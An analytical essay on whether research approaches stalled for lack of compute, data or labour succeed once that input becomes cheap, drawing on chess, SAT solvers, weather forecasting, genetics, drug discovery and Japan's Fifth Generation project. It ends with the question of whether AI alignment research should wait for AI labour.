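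Better ideas can also reduce the computation each step needs. In chess, a player usually has about 35 legal moves, but a program can skip lines that a sensible opponent would never allow. At best, this reduces the multiplier from 35 to its square root, which is the figure of six. Later programs are more selective. One contributor to the forum thread *Computer Chess Strength* says that an extra half-move now often takes less than twice the time, but adds only about 50 points because selective search makes mistakes.

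Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, so even with alpha-beta pruning, searching one half-move deeper takes about 16 times as much compute. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years to beat the best humans at Go. AlphaGo did it in 2016 with very roughly 7,500 times Deep Blue's compute. Under exhaustive search, that increase would have added only about three half-moves of depth. AlphaGo instead combined a 2006 method that samples possible continuations with neural networks trained to judge positions. Hut's pessimism was reasonable for the method he knew. A curve of performance against compute describes a single method, so a hopeless curve is evidence against that method but tells us little about what another could do with the same compute.

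### Old programs on new machines

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared new SAT solvers on an old computer with old solvers on a new one. A SAT solver looks for a way to set the variables in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A formula with n variables has 2^n possible settings, so this is another problem with a combinatorial explosion. The old computer was a Pentium III from 1999, and the new one was a server bought in 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

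| Average number of problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Three solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

New programs on the old machine did slightly better than old programs on the new one. Each combination solved 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one of its three solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

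A comparison of old and new solvers on old and new machines shows why it is hard to divide credit between hardware and software. Moving the old solvers to the new machine gained 27 problems, and running new solvers on the old machine gained 41. Doing both gained 138, or 70 more than the sum. Hardware gets 20% of the credit if it improves first and 70% if software improves first, and neither order is more correct. The test used 200 problems that old machines could at least load, so another set might give different figures.

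The results for individual solvers are more useful for spotting latent promise. Siege, from 2003, was the worst of the three old solvers on the 1999 machine, with 37 problems solved, but the best on the new one, with 93. Grasp, from 1996, led on the old machine with 73 and reached only 76 on the new one. Some solvers of an older type, which do not record the cause of each dead end to avoid repeating it, barely improved. One of these, SATO, went from 15 to 19. Twenty years of hardware improvements helped one approach a great deal and others hardly at all, and the results on the old machine gave no indication of which would benefit.

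A researcher in 2003 could have found some of this out by letting each solver run for days instead of minutes, much as McCarthy had suggested to Moravec. This would have imitated a faster computer only imperfectly, because memory and processors do not speed up at the same rate. The newest solver in the test, MapleSat19, won a 2019 competition but did worse on the 1999 machine than its two modern rivals. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its programmers had tuned it closely to modern hardware.

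Chess allows the same comparison over a longer period. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post by the LessWrong contributor hippke, describes slowing down Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, by limiting how many positions it could examine. It fell to Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a 486 PC from 1994. Moravec estimated that Deep Blue was equivalent to 3 million MIPS, so with better ideas the same strength needed roughly 40,000 times less compute. The test kept memory constant, which slightly favors the old PC. On this evidence, McCarthy's hunch that existing machines might suffice if programmed well enough was right about chess in 1994.

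But nobody could have written Stockfish in 1994, because its developers test each small change by playing thousands of games on volunteers' computers. Some of the apparent improvement in ideas therefore comes from the compute used to develop the program. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised related worries in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He split progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that suits bigger computers, and offered up to $10,000 to anyone who ran the experiment in both directions. Programs designed for today's machines should look weaker on old hardware than a modern program written for that hardware would.

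In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke ran Rebel 6, a leading chess program of the mid-1990s, on a modern processor, where it examined about 200 times as many positions per move as it had on a 1994 PC. Against Stockfish 13 it lost 1,893 of 1,911 games and drew the other 18. From that score, hippke estimated that the faster hardware had raised Rebel's rating by 274 points. This was 23% of the 1,215-point gap between the old program on the old PC and the new program on the new one, leaving 77% for better software. Over the eight years from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13, he estimated that compute's share was 30% to 50%, depending on which ratings he used.

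He attributed the difference to diminishing returns. In tests of a single program, the first doublings of compute add about 300 points each, while a doubling ten doublings later adds about 30. An old program running far faster than it was designed to gains little from more compute, so compute's share will look smaller over longer intervals. He concluded that no fixed percentage is a good answer.

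The neural chess program Leela Chess Zero is an example of the reverse. On a slow processor it needed about twice the compute of Stockfish 8 to reach the same strength, and its disadvantage grew on slower machines. A committee choosing between the two on 1990s hardware would have picked Stockfish, with no way of knowing that neural networks would later help the strongest programs.

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) remains the broadest survey of such evidence. It covers SAT solvers, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, scheduling problems and machine learning. Grace estimated that better algorithms had contributed about 50 to 100 percent as much to progress in these areas as better hardware had. She warned that people tend to measure progress on problems that have gone well. SAT solvers, for example, improved much faster on problems that researchers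 picked afterwards than in yearly competitions.

### Does compute deserve the credit?

A more ambitious measurement comes from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. Neil Thompson's group at MIT collected decades of records in five fields and fitted the same formula to each:

performance = constant + slope × log₁₀(compute)

The slope is the gain from ten times the compute. They also calculated R², the fraction of the variation in performance that the formula accounts for.

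| Field | Gain from 10 times the compute | Variation accounted for | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error lower by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73% to 94% | 18 to 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

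Each tenfold increase in compute brings about the same gain, which is the pattern that the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described would produce. The pattern appears even in fields where nobody is searching a tree of moves. These fields could progress because the compute they used grew by between 38% and 145% a year. Thompson and colleagues conclude that if compute stops getting cheaper, progress in these fields will become too expensive to sustain.

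Thompson and colleagues read the percentages as compute's share of the improvement, and this part of their argument is much weaker. Compute and the quality of the programs both rose almost every year, so the formula would account for nearly all the variation even if better ideas had caused all the improvement and compute had merely grown alongside them. They partly concede this by crediting the gains to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

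Experiments within a field can give evidence that more compute causes better results. American weather forecasters test whether a bigger computer would help by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours. Forecasters and oil companies have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers, which would make no sense if compute did nothing. These are good reasons to believe that more compute helps, but they do not show how much of the total improvement came from it.

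A stricter check in the paper's appendix compares changes from one observation to the next, so that two quantities that merely rise together no longer look related. The chess formula then accounts for 3% of the variation instead of 88%, and the Go formula for 24%. For weather, only the three-day forecast shows a clear effect. Thompson and colleagues object, fairly, that programmers may need years to exploit a new machine, so this check will miss delayed benefits. The protein result depends on only five programs, and the oil result on only one company, after Thompson and colleagues dropped three other companies for sparse or implausible records. The paper also gives two figures for the growth in Go compute since 1990, 100 billion-fold and 390 million-fold.

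The most telling evidence is a second protein analysis in the same appendix, in which the group behind the Rosetta program gave one fixed method more and more compute and so measured its response directly. Compute accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation, which is unsurprising when nothing else changes. But ten times the compute added less than one point on the 100-point scale according to the table of results (3% to 8% according to the accompanying text), compared with 6.7 points in the comparison across different programs. A high R² therefore doesn't show that more compute brings a large benefit. Most of the gain attributed to compute in the main analysis probably came from the new methods that compute made possible, above all AlphaFold.

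Chess gives a similar result. Rebel 6 gained 274 Elo points from about 200 times the compute, or about 120 for each tenfold increase. That is about half the 242 points that Thompson and colleagues found across successive programs. The larger figure is a reasonable estimate of what a field gains from ten times the compute and years to invent ways of using it, while the smaller one is what a single unchanged program gains. An advocate who quotes the larger figure for a stalled approach assumes that people will keep improving it.

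Researchers have looked for the same split in neural networks. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for that factor by removing the main innovations one at a time from small models. Their experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

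"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" examines an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Small-scale experiments and a literature survey accounted for less than 100-fold. The paper then compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage was modest on small models but widened with every increase in compute. Extrapolating it to the largest models explained most of the missing factor and raised the total accounted for to nearly 7,000-fold. Most of the other innovations tested gave about the same benefit at every size. An experiment at one small size could not have told the transformer apart from these, but a few runs at increasing sizes would have shown that its lead was growing.

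## What happened in other fields when the missing input arrived?

Weather forecasters had the right equations almost half a century before they had a computer that could solve them. In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes listed seven quantities that describe the air at any point (pressure, temperature, density, humidity and three components of wind) and proposed one equation for each. If observers measured the atmosphere today, the equations would give its state tomorrow. Bjerknes had no practical way to solve them numerically, so he worked with charts.

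### Richardson's six hours of weather

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist who joined the Meteorological Office in 1913, tried to solve the equations by hand. He divided the atmosphere into columns 200 kilometres long and three degrees of longitude wide, each with five layers, and replaced the equations with arithmetic on neighbouring cells. Covering the globe would take 12,000 columns. According to *Richardson's Forecast* (Lynch, 2022), he spent about two years calculating how two columns over central Europe would change in six hours. He found that the pressure near Munich would rise by 145 hectopascals, about a seventh of normal atmospheric pressure, but the actual pressure had hardly changed.

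Richardson published both the method and the failure in 1922, along with an estimate that 64,000 people would have to calculate continuously to keep up with the weather. Almost nobody took up the method. Cambridge University Press printed 750 copies of his book and was still selling them thirty years later.

Richardson's approach was short of compute, but faster calculation would only have produced the same wrong answer sooner. *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling* (Lynch, 2007) describes a computer model that closely follows his method. From the same starting data, it predicts a pressure rise of 145.4 hectopascals, against Richardson's 145.1, so his arithmetic was sound and the error came from the data. Besides slow weather systems, air carries gravity waves, ripples that travel at speeds comparable to that of sound and are normally too small to matter. Unavoidable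 errors in the wind measurements introduced enormous gravity waves into the data, and Richardson extended their momentary effect over six hours. Smoothing the data to remove these waves cuts the predicted change to less than one hectopascal. Richardson himself had traced the error to the winds and discussed smoothing as a cure.

More compute could have helped in a different way. In the 1920s the mathematicians Richard Courant, Kurt Friedrichs and Hans Lewy showed that a calculation of this kind is reliable only if it moves forward in short enough steps:

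time step ≤ grid spacing / speed of the fastest wave

With a spacing of 200 kilometres and waves moving at 300 metres a second, a time step can last at most about 11 minutes, so a six-hour forecast needs at least 33 steps where Richardson took one. Lynch thinks that many very small steps would have given noisy results that were reasonable on average. So a fast machine could have made up for the missing theory, but only if its user knew to keep the steps short.

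After the war, the mathematician John von Neumann set up a group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton that knew about both problems. Its leader, Jule Charney, derived simplified equations whose solutions include no gravity waves, so the computer could take much longer time steps. *Prediction and Inference* (2024) describes the paradox that Richardson failed because he was too accurate. Charney's simplest version treated the density of air as depending only on its pressure, and nobody seriously believed it could forecast real weather.

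In 1950 the group ran this version on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. According to Yang (2025), in *The First Compute Arms Race*, they worked for 33 days and nights and produced four 24-hour forecasts, each taking about 24 hours to compute. All four had realistic large-scale features. Yang notes that the group was also lucky, because its simplification suited the weather of the American east coast better than the more complicated weather that reaches Britain from the Atlantic.

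The forecasts also needed regular measurements of the upper air, which Richardson had lacked. By 1950 a network of balloons was radioing them back. So numerical forecasting had required balloons, stable methods of calculation and Charney's theory as well as a computer.

### Computers and weather offices

After 1950 several countries knew the method but acquired computers at different times, so Yang's account of their programmes helps separate the effect of computers from that of other factors.

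| Country | Computer | Machine available | First operational forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | BESK, built at home | December 1953 | 1954, for military exercises |
| United States | IBM 701 | 1955 | 1955 |
| Japan | IBM 704 | 1959 | 1959 |
| United Kingdom | Ferranti machine | 1959 | 1965 |

Sweden, the United States and Japan began computer forecasting within about a year of getting a suitable machine. Britain's Meteorological Office had the expertise but had to borrow Manchester University's computer at weekends, and its research director preferred a more realistic model, in which density depends on temperature as well as pressure. That model needed more compute than the office had, and work nearly stopped between 1956 and 1959. Lack of compute explains that interruption, but not why operational forecasts took another six years. They began in November 1965, a month after a new director,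 John Mason, took over and overruled staff who wanted to wait another six to twelve months.

Even in the United States the early forecasts were disappointing. American accuracy scores began to improve in 1958, and computers began to beat human forecasters in 1960, ten years after the ENIAC runs. Lynch later re-ran one of the 1950 forecasts on a Nokia mobile phone in less than a second, at least 86,000 times faster than ENIAC. The useful range of forecasts has grown by about a day per decade, and forecasters now use methods very similar to Richardson's, since they have enough computing power to include the detail that Charney had to leave out. These gains fit the close relation between compute and forecast error that Thompson, Ge and Manso measured.

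### Bigger samples in genetics

Researchers had good reason to expect to find genes that affect the risk of depression. *Epigenetic Modifications of Major Depressive Disorder* reports that five studies of twins, covering more than 21,000 people, attributed about 37% of the differences in risk to genes. One way to look for those genes is a candidate-gene study, in which researchers choose a gene that plausibly affects mood, such as one involved in the brain's use of serotonin, and check whether some variant of it is more common in patients than in healthy people.

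Studies that tested individual genes for a link to depression rarely agreed with one another. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a review written in 2013, counted almost 200 genes that researchers had tested. Researchers had pooled the separate studies for 26 of these genes, and seven of the 26 reached the usual threshold for significance, which chance alone would reach one time in twenty. Chance would explain only one or two of the seven, but journals' preference for positive findings could account for some of the rest.

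Most of these studies were far too small. One pooled analysis of a serotonin receptor gene covered seven studies and 768 patients. The review put its chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated at 6.2%, and the sample it would have needed at about 56,000. The reason is that the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect. For equal numbers of patients and healthy people, a standard approximation is

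patients needed = K / (p × (1 − p) × (ln OR)²)

Here p is the share of gene copies that carry the variant, and OR is the odds ratio, the factor by which one copy multiplies the odds of depression. K is about 7.9 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance threshold. For a variant that 40% of copies carry, a study needs about 1,000 patients if each copy raises the odds by 20%, and about 21,000 if each copy raises them by only 4%.

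Genome-wide association studies test common variants across the whole genome without first guessing which gene matters. A million tests at the usual threshold would produce about 50,000 false alarms, so researchers use a far stricter one, which raises K to about 40. Detecting the variant with the 4% effect then requires about 107,000 patients and as many healthy people. These studies also failed at first. *Gene–Environment Interaction in Major Depression*, a review from the mid-2010s, concluded that they had not clearly identified variants for depression. At that time, neither approach had solid results, and supporters of both could say that their samples were too small.

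Then genotyping became cheap and samples grew from thousands of people to millions. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* reports that genome-wide studies have now linked dozens to hundreds of places in the genome to depression, each with a very small effect. The larger samples did not support the candidate genes. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* describes a study by Border and colleagues that tested 18 of the most studied ones and found little evidence that any of them affects depression.

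The earlier data had already given reason to doubt the candidate genes. For the best-known variant of the serotonin transporter gene, the smallest pooled analysis in the 2013 review, with 275 patients, estimated a 20% increase in odds. Four larger analyses, with 941 to 6,836 patients, estimated 5% to 11%. The estimate for a real effect should settle at some value as the sample grows, but this one had fallen by about half or more. Genome-wide studies had a better record, because for traits such as height they were already finding more variants each time the sample grew.

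### Cheaper tools, dearer drugs

A cheaper input does not always bring results like these. The input may not be what limits the approach, which was the main problem in drug discovery. A rival may make better use of the input, which was the main problem for Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Or researchers may track a number that rises without bringing them closer to their goal, which was the main problem with large simulations of the brain.

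Between 1950 and 2010 the tools of drug research became cheaper about as fast as computers did. Automated screening of compounds, computational chemistry and X-ray crystallography all improved by orders of magnitude, and the cost of sequencing DNA fell even faster than that of computing. Over the same period, the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold. In 2012 Jack Scannell and his colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* quotes their estimate that output per dollar halved roughly every nine years.

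In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell attributes much of the decline to the laboratory models that researchers use to choose which compounds to test in people. A model has high predictive validity if it ranks compounds by how much they would help patients. Scannell argues that predictive validity matters more than testing tens or hundreds of times as many compounds.

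A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that each compound's score in the laboratory has a correlation of r with its benefit to patients, that both follow a bell curve, and that the company picks the highest scorer out of N compounds. The expected benefit, in standard deviations, is

expected benefit = r × m(N)

where m(N) is the average highest value among N random draws. It is about 2.5 for 100 compounds and 3.9 for 10,000. With r at 0.4, testing a hundred times as many compounds raises the expected benefit from 1.0 to 1.5. The company could get the same gain from its original 100 compounds by raising r to about 0.6. If r is close to zero, screening more compounds achieves almost nothing.

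Good disease models also fall out of use once they have succeeded. Animal tests for bacterial infection and high blood pressure identified drugs that worked, the patents expired, and doctors now prescribe cheap generics. Companies therefore moved to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, for which the models are poor. A company that builds a better model gains little from it, because competitors can use what it reveals once early trials are public. As of 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials based on models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

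Drugs per dollar is an imperfect measure of success because it counts a vaccine for billions of people the same as a minor improvement. New drugs also have to improve on a growing number of cheap old ones, so part of the decline in drugs per dollar is a result of earlier success. Yearly approvals stayed at 20 to 30 until about 2010 and have roughly doubled since, partly because genetic methods helped researchers build good models of some rare diseases with simple causes. In those diseases the cheap tools did address the real obstacle, but the resulting drugs have fewer eligible patients.

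More recent figures show a recovery of uncertain strength. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which covers the 200 largest drug companies from 2012 to 2023, puts the cost of a new drug at more than $3.5 billion and concludes that a sustained turnaround "remains elusive". In Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, the expected annual return on research at the largest companies fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Without GLP-1 drugs, the new treatments for obesity and diabetes, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%. Meanwhile, the number of drugs in development grew from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*, then dipped slightly, partly because of a change in how the data were collected.

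### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched a ten-year project to build computers for artificial intelligence. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and the staff at around 100 engineers. The machines were to have many processors and run logic programs, in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer searches for conclusions that follow from them.

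According to the encyclopedia article *Fifth Generation Computer*, the planners wanted 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second, when a workstation managed about 100,000. They therefore needed a gain of 1,000 to 10,000 times in ten years. With speeds doubling every 18 months, ordinary computers would improve about a hundredfold in that time, so parallel and specialised hardware had to supply another factor of 10 to 100. A special machine that is ten times faster than an ordinary one loses its lead in five years unless its makers keep improving it as fast as ordinary computers improve.

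The project built working parallel machines, but ordinary ones overtook them. Tick wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that most foreign researchers considered the lack of commercially competitive hardware the project's main failure. (ICOT was the institute that ran the project.) He pointed to mass-market microprocessors, which became faster every year. Their makers used the same advances in chip-making as the Japanese engineers and could spread the cost over far more buyers. Hewitt's *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) claims that conventional compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, also far outperformed ICOT's. Hewitt championed a competing approach, so he was not a neutral judge.

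Parallel hardware also forced a change in the method. In Prolog, the best-known logic language, a program that reaches a dead end goes back and tries another rule. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) explains that the project's parallel languages instead made the program commit to the first rule whose test succeeded. Programmers therefore lost some of the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive for AI. When the project showed its results to American scientists in 1989, the Los Angeles Times reported that it had gone in a much different direction than its founders had expected.

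Specialists in the field judged the project more kindly. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised the large gains from parallel processing and the use of logic as a single framework for hardware and software. Tick thought the most important result was a generation of trained researchers. But Shapiro (1992), another invited evaluator, compared the evaluation workshop to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two ministry officials present, as one supporter of logic programming after another urged them to keep the institute open longer.

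The project bet on special hardware and on logic as the right basis for AI. It lost the hardware bet to cheap, fast computers within a decade. Computers have since become plentiful enough to test the bet on logic too, and the machines that now hold conversations and respond to speech rely mainly on neural networks.

### Counting simulated neurons

In brain simulation, compute grew as promised. The number of neurons in a simulation rises roughly in proportion to compute, so a graph of one against the other looks like progress. In 2009 IBM researchers announced a simulation of more than a billion simplified neurons on a supercomputer and compared its scale to that of a cat's cortex, but the simulation could do nothing that a cat does. Henry Markram, who had led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne since 2005, attacked the comparison and wanted far more realistic neurons.

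Markram said that year that a simulated human brain could be ready within a decade. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which grew out of his proposal, began in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its direction. The project ended in 2023. It produced databases and software that other researchers use, but no simulated human brain.

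The roundworm *C. elegans* offers a test of whether compute was the obstacle to simulating a nervous system. It has only 302 neurons, which any personal computer can simulate, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Yet decades later, researchers still could not reliably predict the worm's behaviour from the map. The map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly, and often not whether one excites or inhibits the other. Finding that out requires measurements on living tissue, which have become cheaper much more slowly than compute. Before anyone funds the full-size version of an approach, it helps to test it on a case small enough that the supposedly scarce input is already abundant. If the approach fails there too, it is probably missing something else.

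### Why the cases give no success rate

Two of these five fields succeeded, but 40% is not a reliable estimate of how often stalled approaches succeed once their input arrives, because people tend to remember the ones that worked, such as numerical weather prediction. Suppose that 1,000 approaches stall while their advocates wait for some input, and that 100 succeed when it comes. If historians write about 80% of the successes and 5% of the failures, a reader will find 80 successes and 45 failures, and will estimate a success rate of 64% instead of 10%.

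The failures people remember are unrepresentative too. Japan's project and the Human Brain Project are well known because governments announced them and spent hundreds of millions on them. A small group that ran out of money and moved on leaves a few papers that people have little reason to look up.

Drug research statistics have a version of the same bias. Scannell warns that companies attract attention and enter the datasets after a big success. Their results then tend to fall back towards the industry average, so a sample of well-known companies appears to decline even when the industry does not. Studying famous research programmes from the moment they became famous has the same problem.

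A biased set of cases can still disprove a general claim. Drug discovery shows that an input can become vastly cheaper without results improving, and Richardson's forecast shows that an approach can be sound even if its first trial fails badly. The two cases don't show how often either outcome occurs.

To estimate how often a stalled approach succeeds once the missing input arrives, a researcher would have to choose the sample before the outcomes were known. For example, they could take every approach in the grant applications of 1985 whose advocates blamed a lack of compute or data, and follow them all for decades. The histories of forecasting, genetics, drug research and Fifth Generation computing were instead chosen after their outcomes were known. Deloitte's review of its own series comes a little closer to such a sample. Every edition since 2010 named some technology, such as genomics,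 digital biomarkers or AI, as a possible answer to falling productivity, and in each case measurable gains took longer than optimists had expected. But the review covers only a handful of technologies in one industry, and Deloitte both named them and judged how they turned out.

The result would also depend on when the cases were counted. A count made in 1949 would have listed numerical weather prediction as a failure, and one made in 2015 would have listed genome-wide studies of depression as a failure too. Approaches still waiting for their missing input would need a separate category, and the people doing the count would have to decide in advance how long an approach could stay in it.

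## If the input will get cheaper, should researchers start now or wait?

A researcher who is confident that compute will become cheap still has to decide whether to start now or wait. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) derives an exact answer for a single long calculation.

### The waiting rule

They imagined a group with a fixed budget that buys one computer, runs one job on it and never upgrades. Suppose the job would take W months on today's machine, the doubling time is T, and the group waits w months before buying. Then

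finish time = w + W × 2^(−w/T)

Each month of delay costs a month but makes the run shorter. At the outset it shortens the run by W × ln 2 / T months, so waiting pays only if that is more than one month, which means

W > T / ln 2

With an 18-month doubling time the threshold is 26 months. A group with a longer job should wait until the machine on sale could finish it in 26 months:

best delay = (T / ln 2) × ln(W × ln 2 / T)

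The earlier formula for a wait gives the best delay if the gap is the number of months the job would take on today's machines, divided by 26. For a 60-month job, that delay is about 22 months. Machines are then 2.3 times as fast, so the run takes 26 months and the group finishes at about month 48, a year ahead of a rival that started at once.

| Length of the job on today's machine | Best delay | Finish |
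|---|---|---|
| 24 months | None | Month 24 |
| 41 months | 12 months | Month 38 |
| 60 months | 22 months | Month 48 |
| 10 years | 40 months | Month 66 |
| 1,000 years | 13 years | Year 15 |

The exact delay matters little. For the 60-month job, a group that waits one year finishes at month 50, and one that waits three years finishes at month 51.

The doubling time matters more. Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, derived the same threshold for two groups racing to finish a simulation, but warned that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (2020) dates the beginning of the end of easy gains to the turn of the millennium, when the Arizona paper appeared. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, the threshold rises to 35 months. At the pace Del Sozzo and Fleming measured for GPU memory, the threshold is nearly five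 years, so a five-year job that depends mainly on memory should start almost immediately.

A traveller to another star faces the same choice, because a faster ship built later might overtake the first one. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this an incentive trap, since people who always expect faster ships may never leave. He found that one departure date is best. *The Incentive Trap* (Futility Closet, 2020) quotes his figures for a six-light-year journey. With growth of 1.4% a year, the best departure is about 635 years from now, and the trip then takes 145 years. Kennedy thought it irrational to wait for a breakthrough, partly because a change in the growth rate could make an earlier departure better.

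The rule also depends on the group never upgrading. A group that could move its unfinished job to the newest machine at any time would gain nothing by waiting. If it started at once, it would finish the 60-month job in about 31 months. Research is closer to this case, because scientists can change computers every few years and keep what they have learned.

*Computational Asteroseismology*, an astronomy thesis that cites the 26-month rule, describes building a parallel computer. Processor speeds quadrupled soon afterwards, so a much smaller machine could have matched it, but the early machine had already made a new method of analysis feasible.

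### Ten researchers or a thousand

In a 1998 exchange with Hanson, Moravec tried to work out how to divide a research budget between people and computers. He assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year and a workstation costs the same. He also assumed that the workstation does 100 MIPS in year 1, that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and that the price of computing halves every year. He then compared four ways of running the field. The last column multiplies his figures.

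| Researchers | Computing per researcher, in workstations | Year the hardware suffices | Researcher-years until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | 140 |

Dismissing 99% of the researchers would bring the date forward by six years, but the remaining ten could do only 140 researcher-years of work by then, and the necessary discoveries might take 20,000. Moravec thought this was too little for the necessary trial and error, because many contributions depend on luck, and getting lucky takes many attempts.

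Hanson replied that the model left out how many trials AI needed and how that number grew with the number of researchers. He noted that if adding people never reduced what each one achieved, the best plan would be to stop research now and hire millions of researchers the day the hardware became cheap enough.

By Moravec's figures, that plan looks excellent. A million people could do 20,000 researcher-years of work in about a week. If the field invested the $200 million a year it would otherwise have spent, at the 10% return Moravec assumed, it would have more than $11 billion after 20 years.

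Hanson's condition is false because some work has to happen in sequence. If a field needs ten discoveries, each building on the last and taking at least a year, it needs at least ten years however many people join. To have results when the hardware arrives, the field must start at least ten years earlier. But researchers can't always take the steps early, since the benefit of some ideas, such as ReLU, shows up only in large networks.

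The million recruits would also need teachers. Krizhevsky and Sutskever were taught by Hinton, who had stayed in the field when it was unpopular. If researchers abandon a field for 20 years, it loses the people who could train the next generation and the unwritten knowledge of what has already failed.

Tools and data also take time to develop. Labelling ImageNet took two years, and Sweden's first forecasting computer would have had nothing useful to run without an existing method and a network of weather balloons.

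### Which early work keeps its value

Researchers who start early should choose work that cheaper compute will make more useful, because work that only makes up for a shortage of compute is likely to become obsolete.

| Early work | Example | What happened when compute became cheap |
|---|---|---|
| General learning method | Backpropagation | It trained AlexNet and its successors |
| Dataset | ImageNet | It supplied AlexNet's training images |
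| Software | CUDA | It let researchers train networks on graphics cards |
| Trained people | Sutskever, Hinton's student | He helped to build AlexNet |
| Hand-built features | Moravec's example of detectors for reading print | Trainable detectors replaced them |
| Compute-saving trick | Charney's simplified weather equations | Forecasters went back to methods close to Richardson's |

Frenkel also points to the core algorithms of molecular simulation, which have barely changed since programmers first wrote them. Someone in the 1960s could have used Moore's law to predict fairly accurately how large a system people would simulate in 2012, but could not have predicted the new techniques for studying rare events.

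Ordinary computers have often overtaken special-purpose hardware. Moravec told Hanson that robotics groups had spent decades trying to build cheap supercomputers for vision. Each took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less. Such hardware, including Japan's Fifth Generation machines, must start with more than a tenfold lead over ordinary computers to be worth building.

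A useful test is whether anyone would still want the work if compute were a thousand times cheaper. Most of Sutton's examples in *The Bitter Lesson* fail it. Charney's equations fail it too, but they made the forecasts of 1950 possible, so work that fails the test can still be valuable. But a researcher with such a project needs the results soon, because they will lose value as compute gets cheaper.

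### Should safety research wait for AI labour?

Some AI safety researchers now face the same choice with a different input, research labour. They expect AI systems to make it cheap, including for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith builds on his earlier argument that people should try "extremely hard" to use AI labour on alignment.

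The simplest case for waiting rests on the additive model described in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. In this model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of work, and human and AI contributions add up. If AI will eventually do a hundred times as much as people do now, present work is about 1% of the total. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* also argues against relying on present research, in this case for the problems that would remain even if AI systems did what their developers intended. It cites philosophical problems that have seen little progress in 300 years, expects no meaningful progress on them in the next ten, and favors raising the odds that somebody solves them later, for example by pausing the development of the most advanced AI.

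AI can already do some alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten known failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and its human baseline is 28 people who had published on those failures. According to the paper, the results may not extend to open-ended research. The study did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training, and it checked for damage to other abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions.

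The waiting rule supports deferral less than it seems to. Suppose a safety project would take 60 months at today's speed and AI doubles the team's speed every year. A team that waits for the best moment to start and then works at a fixed speed finishes in month 39. A team that starts now and adopts each new tool as it appears finishes in about month 26. So the argument for deferring a project has to be that the team could do something better in the meantime.

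*Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* suggests writing a proposal for a large engineering project now and leaving the execution to later AI. A team might finish ten small projects in six months and then the large one in two more, whereas the large one would have taken seven months if started now. But the post also recommends building infrastructure early, because fitting AI into real projects takes time. It cites an optimistic estimate that one year of threefold speed-up and one of tenfold might add only about six effective years of safety work, after delays and other difficulties halve the benefit.

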